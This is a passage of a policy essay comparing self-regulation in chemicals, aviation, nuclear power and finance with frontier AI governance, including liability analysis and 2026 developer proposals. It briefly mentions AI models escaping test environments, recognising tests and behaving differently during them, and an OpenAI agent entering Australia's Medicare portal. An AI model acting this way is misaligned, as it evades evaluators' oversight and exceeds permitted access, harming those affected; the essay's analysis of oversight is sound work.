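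In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had made a difference. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business. This let them compare the association's members with chemical companies that had not joined.

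Chemical companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. The researcher Michael Lenox attributed the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002).

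King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism. A polluter could join Responsible Care, benefit from its reputation and change little, because the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes. They concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company can therefore leave the effort to others. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified this problem in an Australian study of Responsible Care.

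The companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Two economists, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, later used methods designed to account for such differences and also got a poor result for pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% between 1988 and 2001. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

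The two results may reflect who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If that is the reason, frontier developers should be better at preventing the theft of their models than at stopping a customer from using one to make a weapon. Their poor scores for protecting model weights under the 2023 White House pledges suggest that self-interest isn't always enough to make them guard even against theft.

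The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme after King and Lenox published their study. It replaced the codes with a management system that outside auditors had to certify, and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's evolution remarkable and contrasted its compulsory audits with the voluntary measures of other industries.

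In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He found that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, to discipline members, and often have third parties check compliance. The revised Responsible Care programme fits that description much better than the original did. However, neither Basta's praise nor King's account measures how much certification reduced pollution.

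### Aviation: certification by the manufacturer's employees

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has long delegated part of this work to the manufacturers' engineers. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself. Flying became extremely safe over the decades in which the FAA delegated this work.

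Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at each company, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit of around 1,500 people, whom it chose and managed, and an FAA office of a few dozen staff supervised them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

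The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and everyone aboard both aircraft died.

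FAA officials did not know several important facts about MCAS:

- Boeing had originally designed the software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA staff were unaware of the change.
- In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency.
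- A Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its training specialists agreed in 2016 on the basis of the weaker, earlier version. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those specialists.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in close contact. The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing certification work said they had felt undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers.

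After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet in March 2019, after a second crash and after China, the EU and many other countries had already done so.

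In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened control over it. The FAA must now approve the individuals in a large manufacturer's certification unit and assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with the unit members' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical decisions.

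These reforms are sensible, but in February 2024 an expert review required by the act found that Boeing employees doing this work could still face retaliation. The month before, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault.

Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, has cited aviation as a precedent for AI, saying that the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission because it decided that the two roles could conflict.

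### Comparing these industries with frontier AI

The table sets out the conditions that best explain why the results differed.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator can step in | The NRC can shut a reactor | Agencies enforced the law but not the industry's codes | The FAA could refuse approval but lacked vital facts | No agency has a general power to stop a release |
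| Companies share the cost of an accident | Every reactor owner may have to pay | They shared mainly the damage to their reputation | Boeing and its customers bore most of it | They share mainly the damage to their reputation |
| Inspectors are independent | INPO's staff and people from other plants | The programme did not require any | Boeing chose and managed them | Companies hire their own auditors |
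| Safety is measurable | Yes, through shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment faults | Yes, through emissions and accidents | Largely, through tests against detailed standards | Few measures have general agreement |

Measuring results did little to improve the chemical programme while nobody penalised poor ones. The 737 MAX shows that a powerful regulator can fail if the company controls what the regulator learns. Nuclear power had all four conditions, so its success is weak evidence that frontier AI could do as well with only one or two of them.

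American AI companies have some reason to fear the government. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. But without a published safety standard, an inspector could not have told a developer in advance what would prompt the government to act. By contrast, a nuclear plant manager who ignores the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, knows roughly what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission will punish.

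Frontier AI developers do not share liability for one another's accidents. When OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, its competitors kept releasing models and may have gained customers. Congress could require all frontier developers to help pay for the damage from any one company's accident, as reactor owners must. They would then have a financial reason to inspect one another. Their contributions would be hard to set, because an engineered pandemic could cost far more than all the developers together could pay.

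Finding inspectors for AI companies would also be harder than it was for INPO. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without losing customers to them. Frontier developers compete directly, and an inspector from a rival might learn a training method worth billions of dollars. There are also few frontier developers, so most people with the right experience work for a rival. Independent organisations such as METR could supply some inspectors, but they would need many more staff.

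Measuring safety is the hardest part of the nuclear industry's approach for AI companies to copy. INPO's inspectors could count unplanned shutdowns, which happen far more often than meltdowns and can be a sign of poor management. AI companies could similarly count the times a model escaped its test environment or staff failed to follow up an alert. But a company with better monitoring would report more of these incidents, and might look worse than a careless one. Although a plant's operators may be more careful while an inspector watches, the reactor behaves the same, whereas some AI models recognise tests and behave differently during them.

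Aviation is a closer match in one respect, because an AI developer can change a model or its safeguards after outsiders have tested an earlier version, as Boeing changed MCAS after officials had formed their opinion of it. A rule requiring developers to report such changes and allow retesting would deal with this problem. But it would not cover models that a company uses only internally, whereas an airliner must be certified before it can carry passengers.

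### The proposal for a self-regulatory organisation

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them. Six days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026).

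The plan then lost its government role. Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026) relays reports that a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with rivals on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

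The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported nine days later that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. These details come from unnamed sources, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, could not verify them independently.

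As Li describes the plan, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary pledges, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-model developers, though the standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough.

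Accrediting auditors would fill a gap in the White House Accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. But signatories agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA, so they may choose one before the authority has decided who is qualified.

On 7 October, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicted that Clayton would give the accord's six companies an "implicit green light" to form a self-regulatory organisation. He argued in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that such a body could work, but that nobody would trust it if the six companies alone defined safety. He wanted banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups to join as members and advise on standards. These members could object publicly or go to a government overseer if the companies rejected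 their advice.

Having an overseer would bring the plan much closer to FINRA, whose authority comes largely from the government.

| | FINRA | Planned AI standards authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join | Undecided, with three companies leading the plan |
| Supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency | None |
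| Rules | The SEC must approve most changes | The authority would write its own standards |
| Penalties | FINRA can fine firms and bar people from the industry, and they can appeal to the SEC | The companies have not set out any |

FINRA can threaten a firm with expulsion because an expelled broker generally cannot keep dealing with the public, but a frontier developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can survive losing one. The AI authority would depend on a few large companies for money and staff, and it would have to confront one of its founders if it found Google's safeguards inadequate.

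Public supervision doesn't guarantee that self-regulation will work. Both FINRA and the SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, even though they oversaw his brokerage firm. Brokers' customers can at least complain when their money disappears, but a body meant to prevent engineered pandemics would rarely get that kind of warning.

The new authority could become more like FINRA if the government later put it under a public agency. Clayton oversaw FINRA as chairman of the SEC. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said people wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and his task force was considering compulsory incident reporting. Such reporting would give officials some information of their own, but not the power to overrule the authority's standards.

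Public supervision would also help protect the companies from antitrust claims. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges were protected from an antitrust claim over their commission rates because the SEC had authority over those rates. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the accord's line about companies meeting to set standards might serve as the narrow antitrust waiver that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has sought. That seems doubtful because the accord has no legal force.

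## The arguments for and against leaving risk management to companies

People disagree mainly about who should set the acceptable level of risk, who should check an AI company's work and who should be able to stop a release. Few want companies to do all the work of preventing a catastrophe, or none of it. Supporters of regulation expect a company's engineers to build the safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress for federal rules.

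### Who knows the models best

A developer knows much more about its model than an official who gets access a month before launch, because it has seen the training data, the failed tests and its own employees' doubts. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei repeats a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek: regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

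Opponents reply that the company also has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. Boeing employees knew that a pilot had judged a false activation of MCAS catastrophic, but did not tell the FAA. Information inside a company does not always reach the people who need it, either. OpenAI, for example, missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

Companies also lack some relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its proposal for a federal law, notes that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise on weapons that no private company can replicate. In a line-by-line review of the proposal, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology adds that the government still lacks access to models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent, though it could acquire all of these.

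A good test for biological risk requires knowledge from both AI developers and government. Developers' knowledge of their models is a reason for them to design the safeguards and do much of the testing. But knowing how a model works does not determine how much danger other people should accept, so it gives developers no special claim to make that decision.

### Rules that go out of date

AI models change within months, while statutes usually take years to change. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. The essay adds that governments find it difficult to change a system of regulation once they have committed to it, so an early mistake can last.

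Voluntary policies also go out of date, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. A company can quickly rewrite an outdated policy, but it can also use that freedom to weaken the policy.

Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the aim in the statute and leaving the technical details to a regulator, as New York has partly done. Khan points out that US agencies normally have to give notice, invite comments and explain their reasons when they change binding rules. These steps slow each revision but also make it harder for a company to shape the new rule in private.

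Thresholds based on computing power are among the rules most likely to become outdated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments use them because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Belfield concedes that the approach would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient ways to train models. A dangerous model that needed only 10²⁵ operations to train would fall outside all three state laws until the states lowered their thresholds.

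Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Waiting for that clarity answers the worry about premature legislation, but a government that waits for the same clarity about engineered pandemics may act too late.

### Small firms and established ones

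Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can, so a rule meant to improve safety may also protect them from competition. Belfield replies that very few companies can train a frontier model. He estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what those companies spend on development. California, New York and Illinois also impose most duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million.

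These limits protect a company only while it is small. Khan describes compulsory audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. Whether the start-up can afford them depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's proposal leaves both undecided.

Leaving risk management to companies has not always helped small developers either. In August 2026 the White House showed its voluntary testing framework to a few companies and kept it from the rest, so other developers could not read it as they could a published law. The three companies planning a private standards authority may also end up accrediting the auditors that their future competitors have to hire.

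Small companies also have less to lose from an accident. A start-up worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if its model does as much damage as one from Google. Exempting it from regulation makes sense if its models are weaker, but not merely because it is small.

### Competition at home and with China

A company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) warned that one developer's irresponsible practices could weaken the others' incentives to be careful. By July 2026 many people in the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

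Anthropic has pursued a "race to the top", in which a company makes good practices attractive enough for rivals to copy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on one method. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this method, but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate and that its pursuit of ever more capable models encourages others to race too.

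The record suggests that companies follow a rival's example on safety only when doing so demands little of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But no competitor made a firm promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and Anthropic dropped its own general promise to pause because others might not. A law would apply to all the companies, so a careful company would lose less ground to its rivals by complying than by acting alone.

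A national law cannot restrain foreign competitors. Winter and Bullock argue that restricting AI in democracies might not lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump made a similar argument when he rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

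The argument that regulation would let China catch up is stronger for some rules than for others. A six-month halt could erase much of American developers' lead, while a duty to report incidents within 72 hours would barely affect it. A duty to protect model weights could even preserve the lead, since a thief who copies the weights gets the results of the research without paying for it. Chinese companies also face rules of their own, including security assessments before a public launch.

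Amodei accepts much of the concern about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with limits on China's access to advanced chips, better protection against theft, and measures to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American models. These conditions might make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also make one harder to negotiate with China, where the *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

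### Reputation, lawsuits and Shavell's four conditions

Companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. Winter and Bullock accept that a catastrophic failure would damage a developer's reputation and bring harsh regulation, but they say markets are bad at handling harms that fall on the rest of society. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack became public are some evidence that reputation matters, though it matters less when outsiders are unlikely to learn of a failure or trace it to a company.

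Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who were never its customers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States. Courts judge negligence by asking what was reasonable, and an industry's usual practice doesn't settle the answer. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk without one. A victim of an AI accident could similarly point to a cheap safeguard that a developer left out, even if no other developer used it.

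Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four conditions that help determine whether a society should control a danger through lawsuits after an accident or through safety rules before it.

Liability is attractive when a company knows far more about a risk than the government does, because the company can choose its own precautions and pay if they fail. Developers know more than governments about their models, which favours liability. Their knowledge advantage is smaller for weapons, where governments hold secret information, and for risks that a company would notice only by comparing its incidents with those of its rivals.

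A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell (2005) showed that such a party takes too little care and engages in the dangerous activity too often. The largest developers could pay for some events that California counts as catastrophic, such as those that do just over $1 billion in damage, but none could pay for an engineered pandemic.

A company might escape a lawsuit if its victims never learn that they were harmed or who harmed them. Australia might never have discovered that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal if OpenAI had not sent an email. Victims who know what happened may also choose not to sue, as Hugging Face did. Proving who caused the harm would be even harder if a terrorist had used several models or had run downloaded weights on a private computer.

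*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes a remedy for companies that sometimes escape liability. If victims succeed in half of all cases, courts can double the damages so that the company pays for the full harm on average. This doesn't work when a catastrophe has already bankrupted the company.

Relying on lawsuits can cost less than regulation because courts incur costs only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to be paid every year. But Shavell reports estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Regulation also looks cheap when there are only a handful of companies to inspect. Even a hundredfold increase in CAISI's budget would bring it to about $1 billion a year.

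For the largest harms, the case for regulation is strong because companies may be unable to pay for the damage or may escape liability for it, and cost does little to change that. Shavell similarly thought governments should directly constrain, in important ways, activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. For smaller accidents with an obvious culprit, liability may work well enough. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) finds that using both is generally better, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying, so neither method reduces risk properly by itself.

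### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, a developer can install a $3 billion safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

The $3 billion safeguard reduces society's expected losses by 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is more than three times its cost. The company is worth $1 trillion, and its shareholders cannot lose more than that however large the disaster, so their expected gain is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. A company that cared only about its shareholders' money would not buy the safeguard.

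The table shows how different legal arrangements change what the company saves by installing the safeguard.

| Arrangement | What the company saves | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| It must pay for all harm, whether or not it was careless | 0.1% of $1 trillion = $1 billion | Declines |
| It must pay only if it was careless, and the chance of catastrophe without the safeguard is 0.5% | 0.5% of $1 trillion = $5 billion | Installs it |
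| It must pay for all harm and carry $100 billion of insurance on top of its own assets | $1 billion + 0.1% of $100 billion = $1.1 billion | Declines |
| The law requires the safeguard, with a certain penalty of $2.5 billion for leaving it out | $1 billion + $2.5 billion = $3.5 billion | Installs it |

Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, would not add to the company's incentive here, because the $1 billion is already based on the catastrophe destroying the company. A court could not collect the other $9 trillion. Liability would matter more if the company expected to survive and, without liability, to lose only a fifth of its value. Full liability would then raise the safeguard's value to the company from $200 million to $1 billion, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

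A negligence rule does better because only careless companies pay damages. A company that spends $3 billion on the safeguard avoids the whole $5 billion that it would otherwise expect to lose. This holds only if a judge would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care and damages are the company's only loss. If the judge made a careless company pay only for catastrophes that the safeguard would have prevented, the expected saving would fall back to $1 billion.

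Shavell also notes that negligence rules in general give a company no reason to limit how often it does something dangerous, as long as it takes reasonable care each time. Courts also find it hard to judge choices about research and development. A developer could be careful with every model and still train new ones faster than anyone can learn to control them.

Insurance helps only if the insurer can check whether the company has installed the safeguard and lowers the premium in return. An insurer that cannot check would charge careful and careless companies the same, which could weaken a company's reasons to be careful. Even with a well-informed insurer, the lower premium would make the safeguard worth buying only if this company had about $2 trillion of cover, which is more than any insurer is likely to offer a single company.

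A legal duty works if the company expects to lose more than $2 billion by ignoring it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a tiny fraction of that. An EU fine of 3% of annual turnover would be enough only if the company had turnover above about $67 billion and was sure it would be caught. The European Commission's power to take a model off the market is a much stronger threat.

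The example also makes the regulator's job look too easy. In practice, nobody can say that a safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe by exactly 0.1 percentage points. If the true figure were 0.02, society would gain only $2 billion, and the legal duty would waste $1 billion. The calculation also leaves out any benefits the public loses if the safeguard delays a product, and assumes no rival will cause the same catastrophe with an unprotected model.

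People at AI companies also have reasons other than money to prevent a catastrophe. Executives and engineers could be harmed by one like anyone else, and some of them joined the industry to make AI safer. They may persuade a company to install a safeguard that its shareholders would refuse, but the public would be relying on these particular people to stay in charge and to win every internal argument about safety.

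### Pledges, laws and public consent

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. Governments withdraw commitments too. President Trump ended the duty to report on dangerous models on his own authority, and Australia dropped its mandatory guardrails before proposing new rules a year later. An executive order may last no longer than a company's policy, but a statute is more durable because repealing it requires a public vote in the legislature.

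Companies have a harder time answering the objection that nobody elected them. A developer that releases a model with a small chance of causing mass death imposes that risk on people who have no say in its decisions and may never use its products. OpenAI agrees in its proposal that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules.

Defenders of self-management can answer that elected governments chose this arrangement and that voters can replace those governments. This is a fair reply when a government has said openly how much risk it will let companies take, but none of the governments that rely on developers has done so for frontier AI. The reply also doesn't apply to people in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections but would suffer in a pandemic that began with an American model.

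A better reason for caution is that officials can abuse the power to stop a release. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's models off the market without publishing its evidence, while the two were already in conflict. Two days earlier, Amodei had asked for government power to block dangerous models, but only for four named risks and with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute could include such limits and a right of appeal. The June directive showed that leaving the power out of the statute does not prevent abuse, because officials may use an older law written for another purpose.

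### The developers' own calls for rules

OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to be tested by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. Large developers would also have to undergo annual audits and protect their unreleased weights. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

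Khan mainly objects to the order of events. Congress could override the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests and certify the assessors. In the meantime, companies would face neither the state rules nor working federal ones. She also notes that the testing requirement depends on CAISI's capacity, since a company can release its model if the agency runs late.

OpenAI proposed that companies report serious incidents involving "deployed models". Seven weeks later, it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and its proposal would leave out the research model most responsible for that attack. OpenAI separately proposed regular outside assessments that would cover highly capable models used inside companies, but an assessor might arrive long after an attack.

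Anthropic's proposal came eight days after OpenAI's and went further. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted independent testing for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A public agency or government-authorised private bodies could do the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough.

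At the end of July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world did not yet have the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

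Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond the letter in September and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He wrote that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed placing evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with other governments. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, although he said some forms of coordination would need government support.

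Some legislators also wanted the companies to act. In a letter that month on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The sponsors of the strongest American laws on frontier AI evidently did not think those laws were enough, and the quickest remedy they proposed was another voluntary agreement.

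Readers disagreed about the developers' motives. Alberto took the worries in Amodei's September essay at face value, but describes interpretations that ranged from a marketing ploy before a share sale to a warning that did not go nearly far enough. Investors can take a warning that a product could transform the world as a sign that the product is powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Quartz had already interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei as partly an attempt to position his company.

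Companies' motives are hard to prove, but it is easier to see what each company would give up under its own proposal. OpenAI's proposal would replace several state laws with one federal law and leave release decisions with developers, so it fits the company's interests quite well. Khan finds its narrow focus on catastrophic risks defensible but also convenient, since it leaves out everyday harms such as fraud and discrimination.

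Anthropic's proposal is better evidence of sincerity because it would give the government a veto over the company's own products. Anthropic continued to support such a veto after the government used export controls against it. But clear rules also benefit a company that already faces arbitrary intervention, and a costly licensing system would probably hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a new competitor. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, reports that Amodei's November essay opposes broad federal preemption, so the company was not trying to use a federal law to escape stricter state laws.

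A self-interested proposal may still be a good one. Congress can take OpenAI's idea of compulsory testing and add a power to block models, or accept Anthropic's testing system and let a regulator choose the thresholds. The greater danger is that legislators have too little expertise to change what companies give them. Khan argues that legislators need to develop policy themselves, because approving a company's draft would not be the democratic process that OpenAI says it wants.

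### Positions between self-management and licensing

Compulsory transparency is the easiest intermediate option to introduce. Khan says Congress could enact it sooner than any other part of OpenAI's proposal, because companies already publish frameworks and California and the EU have already written rules for them. Its weakness is that the company writes the report and decides what to leave out. Khan suggests that companies file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, and that someone outside the company settle disputes over what the public may see.

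Audits test whether a company has done what it committed to in writing. OpenAI wants auditors to work to common standards and wants CAISI to certify outside assessors, which would address two gaps in the White House Accord. Khan questions whether the government needs to create a private industry of assessors. Because there are only about five leading developers, she thinks a public team might be quicker to set up and more independent. Private assessors can pay higher salaries than a public team, but they depend on the developers for business.

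Clearer liability could strengthen both. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear power, where an operator remains responsible for harm done by outsiders if it failed to secure its plant. The same principle would make an AI developer pay when a criminal misused a model the developer had protected poorly. American nuclear law also caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues see the cap as a way to persuade companies to accept strict standards, but acknowledge that it does not reduce the damage an accident causes.

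The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that following safety standards should sometimes reduce the damages a company owes and sometimes rule out lawsuits altogether. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits may stop a company from developing an innovation that benefits society more than it benefits the company. Reducing liability this way is reasonable when regulators know what a good standard looks like. For frontier AI they mostly don't, so a company could follow a weak standard, cause a disaster and owe nothing. OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors" of this sort, although Khan notes that it leaves others to write the rest of the liability rule.

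Winter and Bullock would build up the government's capacity before giving it many rules to enforce. They want it to gather information from developers, protect whistleblowers, develop its own tests and write definitions that it can update quickly. They would avoid heavier regulation until the need was clear, but they argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing for it. They think a measure with only a 5% chance of some benefit would justify its cost, given how much might be at stake.

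That is a persuasive argument for spending more on testing institutes, which cost little compared with the industry they study, but a less persuasive one for delaying regulation. Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, before the summer's break-ins, and did not say what evidence would show that it was time to regulate. British ministers attached much the same condition to their 2024 promise of a frontier AI law, and had still not proposed one by the end of 2026.

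A government can also build capacity and impose duties at the same time. Officials learn to read incident reports by receiving them, and few people will train as AI auditors until companies have to hire them. Duties that need little judgement, such as reporting incidents and securing weights, could start almost at once. A power to block a release needs testers who can recognise a dangerous model, so it makes sense to introduce that power later, provided the statute sets the date.
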